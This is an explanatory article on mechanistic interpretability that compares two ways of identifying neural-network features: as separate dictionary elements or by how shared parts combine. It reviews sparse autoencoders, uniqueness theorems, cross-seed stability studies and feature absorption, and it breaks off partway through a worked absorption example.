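# Identifying neural network features by how shared parts are arranged

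## What makes two features the same or different

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. It usually describes a network in terms of features, which are properties or variables that the network represents and can use in later computation. For example, a language model could have features for "this text is in French" and "a bracket is still open". Researchers mostly report features as a list, with one entry for each. An alternative is to start from parts that many features share and tell features apart by how those parts combine. Work relevant to this alternative is spread across several research programmes, with no single school or paper behind it. The choice between the two approaches affects how researchers count a network's features, find the same feature in another model, or remove one feature without damaging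 others.

### Vectors, directions and circuits

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, its activation vector. A transformer, the design behind current language models, holds one such vector for every position in the text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the transformer's components as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at a single position. Both add their output to whatever the stream already holds, so that, normalisation aside, the vector after layer ℓ is a plain sum:

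*h*(ℓ) = *h*(0) + everything that the heads and MLPs of layers 1 to ℓ have added

Here *h*(0) is the vector with which the model encodes the raw input.

A neuron is one coordinate of an MLP's hidden layer. A direction is more general: any fixed vector φ in the space, which may mix all the coordinates at once. Projecting an activation vector onto a direction (multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products) measures how much of that direction the vector contains. According to the linear representation hypothesis, directions are what carry features:

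*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is one feature's direction, and each α is the strength of that feature on the current input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reduces the hypothesis to two claims, that concepts combine by adding their vectors and that the intensity of a concept is the scale of its vector. A strong version holds that every concept works this way, and a weak version holds that some do. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version, for instance in experiments that change a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along a single direction. They also find enough counterexamples that they call the hypothesis a useful approximation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features.

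That work also gave the standard demonstration of superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. In it, small networks learned to compress a list of made-up features into a shorter vector and then reconstruct the list. One network had two dimensions for five features. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three, but when each feature was rare enough, it stored all five.

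Features in superposition interfere with one another. If five directions of length 1 are spaced evenly round a circle, 72 degrees apart, a feature present at strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and as −0.81 on the other two directions. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, removes all four false readings and leaves the true one at 0.69. But if two features that are not neighbours are both present at strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.81 − 0.31, which is below zero, so both disappear, while the absent feature between them reads 0.31. Superposition is therefore useful only when such combinations are rare.

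It would also explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Other causes are possible. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own.

The remaining term is the circuit, a subgraph of a network's computation that researchers believe is responsible for a behaviour. Its nodes are heads, MLPs or features, and its edges are the connections through which one node's output affects another. Two circuits with the same nodes are therefore different if their edges differ.

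### What researchers mean by "feature"

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers use "feature" for single neurons, linear directions and the nodes of circuits, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Researchers also disagree about what the concept is for, and that disagreement is more relevant to whether two features are the same.

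In the most demanding use of the term, features are the computational primitives of a network, the variables of the program it runs, such as a decompiler might recover from machine code. But there may be no single such program. Researchers have explained one MLP layer of a small network for modular addition (adding as on a clock face) in three ways. They first checked, input by input, that the layer multiplies sines and cosines. They then conjectured that it does so through the identity *xy* = ((*x*+*y*)² − (*x*−*y*)²)/4, with rough piecewise-linear versions of the squares. A later analysis found that the layer approximates an integral. If the primitives are this hard to identify in a small network, we shouldn't expect to read them directly off a large language model.

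In practice, the standard is lower. Researchers treat a salient property of the input as a feature if they can manipulate its representation with sensible results. Barez and colleagues similarly define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. They add that finding one such structure does not rule out others. For example, a direction that switches a model's refusals on and off may not be the only thing in the model that represents refusal.

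Theoretical work often skips the problem by specifying the features in advance. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, each feature is one entry in an input list that the experimenters defined.

These uses of "feature" give different tests of sameness. When the experimenters wrote the list of features, two features are the same if they have the same number on it. In the everyday use, two features are the same if the same inputs activate them and the same manipulations have the same effects. Someone looking for computational primitives needs a stricter test, because a network could pass this one on every input anyone tried while computing with quite different variables.

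Some of the confusion arises because "feature" sometimes refers to a thing inside the model and sometimes to a thing in the world, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. A polysemantic neuron is a single vehicle with several contents. If a model had two separate refusal directions, they would be different vehicles with the same content. The dispute over whether to identify features by a list of their parts or by how those parts are arranged is mainly about vehicles.

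### Lists and arrangements

On the component account, a network's features are separate items in a list, and two features differ when they are different items. Researchers apply this account with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn such a list from a model's activations. The account is appealing because a researcher can inspect, label or delete one item at a time. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the account makes sense only if features form a "bag" without internal structure, whereas the positions of features relative to one another seem to reflect both meaning and function.

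Lewis Smith's 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues against a strong form of the component account, which holds that every mechanism in a network breaks down into linear directions that each have a specific function. A mechanism that cannot be broken down this way would be evidence against that view. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and put "is wrong" in the title.

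On the structural account, a feature or circuit is identified by how its shared parts combine, so the same parts can make different features, much as the same three letters make "rat" and "tar". Arrangement can mean four things. The first is the strengths of the shared parts, since two neurons active at 3 and 1 may stand for something other than the same neurons at 1 and 3. The second is the parts' roles, which distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". The third is interaction, where two parts together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. The fourth is wiring, where the same attention heads do different things because different connections between them are in use.

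Of the four, strengths give the weakest reason to prefer the structural account, because a set of strengths is a direction, and directions can simply be listed. The arrangement adds something only if the parts matter in their own right. For example, knowing which parts two features share should help predict how altering one feature affects the other.

### Blue eggs and red cubes

Suppose a vision model has to name the object in a picture, and there are only four kinds of object. At one layer, its activation vector has two coordinates: colour, which is 1 for blue and −1 for red, and shape, which is 1 for an egg and −1 for a cube. We can describe this layer in two ways.

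| Object | Activation vector | With two property directions | With four object directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue egg | (1, 1) | 1 × colour + 1 × shape | √2 × "blue egg" |
| Blue cube | (1, −1) | 1 × colour − 1 × shape | √2 × "blue cube" |
| Red egg | (−1, 1) | −1 × colour + 1 × shape | √2 × "red egg" |
| Red cube | (−1, −1) | −1 × colour − 1 × shape | √2 × "red cube" |

The property directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each object direction is a unit vector pointing at its own corner of the square, so "blue egg" is (1, 1)/√2. Both descriptions reconstruct all four vectors exactly. In the property description, a blue egg is an arrangement of two parts that other objects share, whereas in the object description it is a single item.

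Reconstruction does not distinguish the property description from the object description, and the usual tie-breakers favour different ones. The property description has a shorter list, with two entries instead of four. The object description uses fewer entries at a time, one instead of two, and has a smaller total strength, √2 (about 1.41) instead of 2. Total strength is what the standard sparse autoencoder penalises. None of these measures depends on what the network does with the vector.

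Whether two features are the same could depend on how later layers use them. Suppose two networks have the same activation vectors. In the first, the next layer takes in colour and shape separately and scores each object by adding them up. In the second, the next layer has four detectors, one for each object. The blue-egg detector is ReLU(colour + shape − 1), which gives 1 for a blue egg and 0 for the other three objects. Both networks identify every object correctly from the four ordinary vectors. If a blue egg's shape is erased, moving its vector from (1, 1) to (1, 0), the first network still has the colour, and only blue egg and blue cube tie for the highest score. In the second network, all four detectors fall to zero, so the colour is lost too. If a feature is something that later computation can use, the two networks have different features. Smith leans the same way in his essay and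 his comments on it, holding that function gives representations their meaning and not the other way round.

The list can always be made longer. If the researchers examined the model on twenty pictures, they could give each picture its own entry and again reconstruct everything perfectly, with one entry in use at a time. Sharkey and colleagues note that as dictionaries get larger and sparser, they end up with one entry per data point. So descriptions of this layer range from memorised cases, through classes of cases that the network treats alike, to the true variables of the computation. People have used "feature" for every point in this range.

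The near end of that spectrum still has uses. If a network treats all blue eggs alike, a tester can check four classes of picture instead of every picture. Some knowledge, such as the birthdays of celebrities, probably has no form more compact than a table. Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They would judge each decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose. That seems right for choosing a description, but there are still facts about the network, such as whether it contains the blue-egg detector.

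### Sharing by meaning and sharing for room

The idea that representations share parts is much older than language models. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasted a local scheme, with one unit for each entity, with a distributed one, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many entities. In its example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections from every unit in the chimpanzee pattern. Gorillas have a similar pattern, so the network also predicts that gorillas like onions, without having been trained on that fact. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the connections from the units that all apes share are corrected, and the network predicts the liking only for chimpanzees. To represent chimpanzees and onions together, the network uses separate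 groups of units for the one who likes and the thing liked, which was an early answer to the problem of binding items to roles.

Overlap is useful here. Hinton and colleagues remarked that patterns at right angles would prevent all interference but would also end this automatic generalisation. In the five-direction circle above, overlap is only an error to filter out. The term "distributed representation" has come to cover both cases. *Distributed Representations*, an informal note by Chris Olah of Anthropic (2023), argues that the term conflates two strategies, composition and superposition.

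These examples, borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, are codes for coloured shapes in neurons that are either on or off. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen objects. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one per object. A compositional code uses eight, four for colours and four for shapes, and turns on one of each to represent an object. A dense code, which is superposition at its maximum, needs four neurons, because four on-off units have 2⁴ = 16 patterns.

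The codes differ in which sets of objects a later neuron can pick out with a weighted sum. With the local code, it can pick out any set, for instance black circles and white triangles but no black triangles or white circles. With the compositional code, it cannot pick out a set like that. In the egg and cube example, any weighted sum of colour and shape, plus a constant, has the same total over the blue egg and red cube as over the blue cube and red egg, so it cannot be above a threshold for both objects in one pair and below it for both in the other. With the dense code, a weighted sum cannot in general pick out even a single colour.

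Olah warns that a successful linear probe is poor evidence of how a network divides up its features. A linear probe looks for a property by fitting a weighted sum of neuron activations. It would find "red" in the local code by adding up the neurons for red objects, but he does not think that the code has a red feature.

Objects can share neurons in both the compositional and the dense code, but for different reasons. In the compositional code, a green square and a green circle share a neuron because both are green. When two objects share a neuron in the dense code, it is only because of how they happened to be numbered, so the overlap can't be used to predict anything about them. A structural account based only on shared neurons could not distinguish these cases.

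The two strategies also compete for the same activation patterns. Features that combine freely need a distinct pattern for every combination, so *n* yes-or-no features take up 2ⁿ patterns. Four neurons can represent four such features, or sixteen items that occur only one at a time, but not sixteen features that combine freely. A code can mix the two strategies when most features are absent most of the time, because combinations that rarely occur leave patterns free. Thorpe also describes a mixed code, in which neurons A and B together represent "green" and D and E together represent "square". Colours share neurons with other colours, so the code needs fewer neurons, but it still represents a green square as green plus square.

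## When each feature is one dictionary element

On the component account, the direction for "green" in Thorpe's mixed code is one entry in the list. A researcher who has found that direction no longer needs to know which neurons it involves, so it doesn't matter that "green" shares them with other colours. This approach requires a way to recover the entries from activation vectors that mix many of them together. It also requires a reason to believe that the recovered list is the only good one, since there were two good lists in the example of the eggs and cubes.

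### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They used 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

An SAE starts with its encoder, which gives each latent a number by taking a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates and adding a constant. A sparsity rule then turns most of these numbers into zero. With a ReLU as the rule, the activation of latent *i* on the vector *x* is

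*f*ᵢ(*x*) = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · (*x* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ)

where *w*ᵢ holds the latent's encoder weights, *c*ᵢ is its constant, and *b* is a fixed vector that the SAE subtracts from every input. The decoder then rebuilds the input. It multiplies each activation by that latent's direction *d*ᵢ, a vector of length 1, and adds up the results:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

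‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁(*x*) + *f*₂(*x*) + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The L1 penalty is the total strength of the active latents, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, an SAE with at least as many latents as neurons could reach zero error by copying each neuron into its own latent.

The penalty also shrinks the activations of latents that should be on. Later designs avoid this with other sparsity rules. A JumpReLU SAE keeps a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest values and needs no penalty.

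When there are more latents than neurons, infinitely many sets of activations add up to the same vector. Sparsity makes the problem solvable, because usually only one of those sets has very few active latents. Finding that set exactly is computationally intractable in general, and an SAE only approximates it. Bricken and colleagues preferred an SAE to stronger algorithms partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be able to extract similar features.

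A trained latent is a direction and a number for each input, so someone still has to name it. Researchers collect texts that activate the latent, look for what they have in common, and write a short description. Language models now do much of this work. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) scores a description by how well it distinguishes 100 texts that activate the latent from 100 that do not. The average score for SAEs with 32,768 latents was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

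Bricken and colleagues require a good description of when a latent is active. They also require that changing the latent affect later computation in a way that fits the description, and that the latents together account for much of what the layer does. They train their SAE only on reconstruction, so a latent's effects on the model's output are independent evidence about whether its description is right.

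But training only on reconstruction can also favour the wrong list. A ReLU SAE's activations are never negative, so for the eggs and cubes it would need four latents for the properties (blue, red, egg and cube) instead of two. The property list is then no longer shorter, and the L1 penalty favours one latent per object because the total activation is lower, even if the next layer reads colour and shape separately.

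### When only one list is possible

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, set out conditions under which a second, equally good list cannot exist. They start by turning the linear representation hypothesis into an exact postulate:

*f*(*x*) = *Az*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's vector for the text *x*. The columns of *A* are *M* feature directions, called atoms, and *z*(*x*) lists how strongly each atom is present. These strengths are never negative, and at most *K* of them are above zero for any one text. *M* is the dictionary's size and *K* is its description length.

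The directions also can't come close to cancelling each other out. For some fixed γ > 0, any combination of up to 2*K* of them, with weights *v*, must have length at least γ‖*v*‖. Two different descriptions then never give the same vector, because each uses at most *K* directions, and their difference, which uses at most 2*K*, can't be zero.

Theorem 1 compares the atoms with any other dictionary that meets the same requirements and reproduces every vector exactly. If the data are rich enough, the other dictionary cannot have a shorter description length than *K*. If it has the same size and description length, it is the same dictionary in a different order. If it has fewer than *M* directions, it must use at least 2*K* of them for some input.

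Peng and colleagues explain the intuition with a game of inventing vocabulary. Someone looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. With a very small vocabulary, they might choose the single word "sidewalktree" to describe the whole view. To describe a tree on its own, they then need a second word, "nosidewalk", and have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The dictionary now has two words, as many as if they had chosen "tree" and "sidewalk", but describing the lone tree takes two words instead of one.

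The proof matches spaces first, then single directions. The combinations of any *K* atoms fill a *K*-dimensional space, which the rival dictionary must cover with finitely many sets of directions. Finitely many lines cannot fill a plane, and the same holds in higher dimensions, so one set of rival directions must cover the whole space. If the rival has the same size and description length, each set of *K* atoms shares its space with a set of *K* rival directions. When two sets of atoms have exactly one atom in common, their spaces meet only along that atom's direction. The rival's matching spaces must meet there too, so the rival dictionary must contain that direction.

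This last step shows why the data have to be rich. If trees and sidewalks always appeared together in equal amounts, "sidewalktree" would be a good atom. The theorem requires every set of *K* atoms to occur together, at strengths that vary enough to fill the space. Real text does not meet this condition, since if "single word" and "legal contract" are both features, no text has both. In fact, no finite collection of texts meets it when *K* is 2 or more, because finitely many vectors lie on finitely many lines. The theorem is therefore about an idealised model with a continuous range of inputs.

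The conclusion also depends on the postulate. Peng and colleagues point out that a sceptic could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. To test whether the theory describes real models, they needed predictions that could fail.

### What a dictionary that is too small should find

Nobody knows *M* for a real model, and any SAE is probably too small to hold all the model's atoms. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which a small SAE will still recover the most common atoms instead of blends like "sidewalktree".

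Let *p*ᵢ be the prevalence of atom *i*, meaning the share of inputs on which it is active. Rank the atoms by prevalence and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of the prevalences of all atoms after the *m*-th. This is the average number of active atoms per input that a dictionary of size *m* has no room for. The theorem guarantees that the dictionary approximately recovers atom *i*, both its direction and the inputs on which it is active, whenever

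*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* × *T*(*m*)

where *C* is a constant that does not depend on *m* or *M*. As the dictionary grows, *T*(*m*) shrinks and more atoms qualify.

This result rests on several assumptions. The dictionary's reconstruction error must be within a constant factor of the best possible, and its description length must match *K*, which is unknown for real models. Whenever one atom is active, every other atom must have some minimum chance of being inactive. A further theorem relaxes this last condition for nested features, such as jazz within music.

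The guarantee is also weak. If an atom's prevalence falls with the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, so a dictionary 32 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about 5.7 times as many atoms. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

Theorem 2 leads to two predictions about the stability of SAEs. Many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger SAE trained on the same data, and SAEs trained on different datasets should share the latents for atoms that are common in both.

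### Stability across size and training data

Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn each text into one vector so that search systems can compare texts. Using about 90 million texts from 13 datasets, they trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents. Two latents matched if the cosine between their decoder directions was at least 0.7. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They paired latents one to one and counted a latent as persistent if it had a match in every larger SAE.

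| Latents in the SAE | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched in a second Gemini SAE of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The second Gemini SAE differed from the original only in its random seed. About 70% of the directions in SAEs of size 4,096 persisted through five larger SAEs. The proportion was lower at sizes 512 and 32,768, but the number of persistent directions grew with SAE size, as the theory predicts. For Gemini, it rose from 303 at size 512 to 2,974 at 4,096 and 15,881 at 32,768. Persistent latents also tended to be more prevalent. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more prevalent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92% of the time.

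Chance cannot explain these matches, because two random directions in a space with 3,072 dimensions, like that of the Gemini model, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But a cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two latents the same. It allows an angle of about 45 degrees, and an equal mixture of two perpendicular atoms has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them. In the egg and cube example, the "blue egg" direction would match "blue", "blue cube" would match "cube", "red cube" would match "red" and "red egg" would match "egg". The object dictionary and the property dictionary would then agree completely, even though they are the two descriptions we want to tell apart.

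A stricter rule, which Peng and colleagues call exclusive matching, helps here by counting a pair only if neither latent has another candidate above 0.7. "Blue egg" is equally close to "blue" and "egg", so the rule would exclude it. The rule made little difference in their test across training data.

For that test, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the full collection and on four of its subsets. Between 26% and 59% of latents had matches across datasets, or 25% to 57% under exclusive matching. They compared this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. PCA directions matched at most 15% of the time, with a median of 1%.

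The upper end of the SAE range should be read with caution because the full collection contains all four subsets, and some of the subsets overlap. Only two pairs of subsets have no datasets in common, one split by whether the data came from Wikipedia and the other at random. PCA is also an easy baseline to beat, since its directions can rotate freely when the data vary about equally along several of them. SAEs that differ only in their seed are a more informative comparison. Those matched 87% of the time at size 4,096 and 54.5% at size 32,768, so the figure at 16,384 is probably somewhere in between. Changing the data as well as the seed lowers the agreement, but much of the disagreement would remain if only the seed changed.

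These tests used embedding models, which limits what we can learn from them about features. An embedding is a model's final output and is then mostly compared with other embeddings. The activations inside a language model feed into later layers, which may combine them in complicated ways. If a feature is something that later computation can use, the tests need to be repeated on those activations, and Peng and colleagues name this as a natural next step.

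### Keeping atoms apart

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, did work with the internal activations of language models, as well as those of image generators. They also define atoms as directions whose sparse combinations rebuild the activation vectors, but add a condition on how close two atoms may be. If μ is the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, between any two atoms, they require

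μ < 1/(2*K* − 1)

Suppose two different descriptions, each with at most *K* atoms of length 1, gave the same vector. Subtracting one from the other leaves at most 2*K* atoms whose weighted sum is zero. The atom with the largest weight must be cancelled by the others, of which there are at most 2*K* − 1, and each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it. This is impossible if (2*K* − 1)μ is less than 1, so under that condition the description is unique.

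The limit tightens quickly as *K* grows, from a cosine of 0.33 when *K* is 2 to about 0.01 when *K* is 50. Hu and colleagues measure these cosines after a linear change of coordinates, because ordinary angles depend on the coordinates in which a network stores its activations. Stretching the activation space and undoing the stretch in the next layer can change those angles without changing the network's behaviour.

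They score a dictionary in two ways. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reconstructs. Stability, in their sense, is about whether the atoms within one dictionary can be told apart, and has nothing to do with whether another training run would find them again. It is the largest fraction *q* for which the condition holds when μ is the cosine that a fraction *q* of pairs stay within and *K* is the number of active latents that a fraction *q* of inputs stay within. These are the averages over six layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, on text from Wikipedia:

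| Sparsity rule | Activations that it keeps | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | All positive ones | 75.5% | 85.6% |
| TopK | The 50 largest | 88.7% | 39.3% |
| AbsTopK | The 50 furthest from zero | 88.1% | 39.1% |
| JumpReLU | Those above a threshold | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| BiJumpReLU | Those above a positive threshold or below a negative one | 97.3% | 99.8% |

Hu and colleagues designed BiJumpReLU, which lets one latent stand for a property and its opposite, so a single colour latent could cover both blue and red. It had the best average on both scores in all eight combinations of model and dataset, with stability always above 98%. They also prove that an SAE with such thresholds can recover the atoms exactly if every active atom is strong enough to stand out from the interference.

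The stability score is less demanding than the condition behind it, because the uniqueness proof requires every pair of atoms to be below the limit, while the score leaves out the worst pairs. No dictionary the size of the Gemma-2-2B SAEs could meet the full condition at *K* = 50. These SAEs have about 221,000 latents in a space with 2,304 dimensions, and by the Welch bound, any set of that many directions includes a pair with a cosine of at least 0.02, which is above the limit.

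The score also depends heavily on how many latents are active at once. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions would have a stability of about 37% at *K* = 50, close to the 39.3% for TopK, and about 78% at *K* = 20. So TopK's low score is mostly due to keeping 50 latents active. If the cosines were spread like those of random directions, a score of 99.8% would require nearly every input to use eight latents or fewer.

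Using few latents makes a description less ambiguous, but a lookup table with one entry per input would also get perfect scores for fidelity and stability. This is a concern for these SAEs because each has 221,000 latents, and Hu and colleagues trained it on only 300,000 activation vectors from one layer. By contrast, Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion vectors for at most 131,072 latents.

Hu and colleagues offer evidence that latents with higher stability scores are easier to interpret. They sampled latents from 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE type and judged what proportion of the inputs activating each latent shared a common meaning. Across the combinations, the rank correlation between this proportion and stability was 0.71. However, the proportion would also be high for a latent that responds only to a few similar inputs.

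### Human concepts and combinations of atoms

Even if a network has a unique list of atoms, those atoms need not correspond to human concepts. Hu and colleagues checked this with HowNet, a database in which experts define words using about 2,500 basic units of meaning called sememes. They kept the 2,135 sememes that apply to at least two entries, and trained BiJumpReLU SAEs on the activations for HowNet's roughly 123,000 English entries at every layer of three language models.

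Each sememe then corresponds to a set of words, and each latent to the set of words that activate it. For each sememe, Hu and colleagues looked for the latent whose set overlapped best with the sememe's set. They then built a combination by repeatedly adding whichever latent, from any layer, improved the overlap most. Only about 1% of sememes needed a single latent. Most needed more than six, and sememes that covered more words tended to need more latents.

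Hu and colleagues conclude that atoms are finer than human concepts and that concepts are composed of atoms. This means that one entry in the component account's list will rarely be a whole concept. Deleting a single latent to remove a concept may remove only part of it, and Hu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why edits to models are often incomplete.

The result is weaker evidence about how the model itself combines its atoms. Covering the category "animal" with one latent for dogs, another for cats and so on is more like listing its members than composing a meaning. The selected latents can also come from different layers, so the whole combination may not be present in any single layer. The SAEs also had between 143,000 and 147,000 latents, more than the number of words they were trained on. With that many latents, each could easily have represented only a small group of words,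 and a broad category would then need many of them whatever the model's own units were.

### Different seeds, different latents

If there is one correct list, two SAEs trained on the same data should find nearly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose tested this by changing only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same counterpart when they compared encoder weights as when they compared decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both, which is a stricter rule than Peng and colleagues used.

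For SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, only 42% of latents were shared across seeds. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight.

ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had more latents in common than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs had found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

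Judging by their descriptions, the latents that do not reappear are more than noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its closest counterpart in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. So a convincing description does not show that a latent belongs to the one correct list. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have obtained plausible descriptions even from SAEs trained on transformers with random weights.

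Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a universal list of features. Peng and colleagues can reply that Theorem 2 guarantees agreement only on the most prevalent atoms. Larger dictionaries include more rare atoms, so a smaller share of their latents should match. This fits Peng and colleagues' own results with two seeds, where the share fell from 91.8% to 54.5% while the number of matching latents rose from 470 to 17,856. The reply is testable because it implies that the latents that don't match across seeds should be rarer than those that do.

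Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other runs, comparing only decoder directions. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of text positions on average and unstable ones on 0.18%.

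The unstable latents also had less effect on the reconstruction and on the model's predictions of the next word. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted some stable latents from the reconstruction and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones, because the unstable ones were active less often. Deleting the unstable latents still made only a small difference, far less than deleting the stable ones. Many of the unstable latents responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words.

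The unstable latents lie in a similar region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions change. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run uses a different set of axes for the same underlying space. In their synthetic test, SAEs also recovered the space that a group of known features occupied, but not the individual features. Some of the overlap between real runs is expected, because the unstable latents spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, and two unrelated sets that large would also overlap considerably.

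For this part of the network, the space that the latents share is a better candidate for the unit than the individual latents, which are the wrong thing to compare between runs. Treating each feature as one dictionary element works much better for the stable latents, which account for most of the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE mainly out of latents that recur across runs, and after brief further training it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Such an SAE gives researchers a more reproducible list of latents. But a latent that recurs in every run may still be a combination, because runs can also agree when they all have the same bias. For example, the L1 penalty would bias every run toward a single latent for "blue egg".

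## When dictionary elements are themselves combinations

A latent for "blue egg" is a composite latent, because its direction combines more basic directions. If an SAE had many composite latents, they would overlap, and researchers could not understand or delete one without considering what it shares with the others. Training for sparsity might produce composites however the researcher sets up the SAE, or they might appear only because the SAE has too few latents or too few active at once. In the second case, a better-trained SAE would replace the composites with their parts.

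### Why sparsity can favour "red triangle"

As with "blue egg", the L1 penalty favours one "red triangle" latent over separate latents for "red" and "triangle" because the total strength is lower. This is true whether or not red things are usually triangles. In a TopK SAE, the single latent takes one of the *k* places instead of two, leaving a place for another latent.

Each composite takes up a dictionary element, however. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of nine objects that combine three colours with three shapes. An SAE with six latents can represent all nine only by using one latent for each colour and each shape. With nine latents, it can use one for each object, which is sparser because each object activates one latent instead of two. Enlarging the dictionary can therefore replace latents for basic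 properties with latents for combinations.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the idea by adapting Elhage and colleagues' toy networks to use inputs whose features occur in sets. They reported that SAEs learned the sets instead of the "true" features. But in the comments on the post, a reader showed that for the first dataset, other directions gave a lower loss than the intended ones. One of the researchers agreed that the dataset's true features were not the intended ones, so the SAE had not learned composed features. Choosing the features in advance therefore does not guarantee that the data have that structure.

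### Splitting and absorption

Composites also form when one feature is a special case of another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes feature splitting, in which a latent for "math" in a small SAE may split into latents for "algebra" and "geometry" in a larger one. This can be useful if the larger SAE keeps the general latent and adds the narrower ones, but sometimes the general latent disappears. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of an SAE with latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation, even though punctuation may be the category the model uses.

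In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. For example, a latent for "starts with S" might be active on most words that start with S but not on "short", because the latent for "short" now includes the "starts with S" direction. The general latent's description looks right, but someone using the latent as a detector would miss words like "short".

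A small calculation shows why training leads to this. Suppose that 4 of 100 words starting with S are "short". The "starts with S" feature has strength 1 on all 100, and the "short" feature adds a perpendicular part of strength 0.3 on those four.

| | Separate latents | "Short" absorbs "starts with S" |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents on each "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Total strength over the 100 words | 101.2 | 100.2 |
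| Sum of the two latents' lengths across the 100 words | 10.6 | 11.9 |

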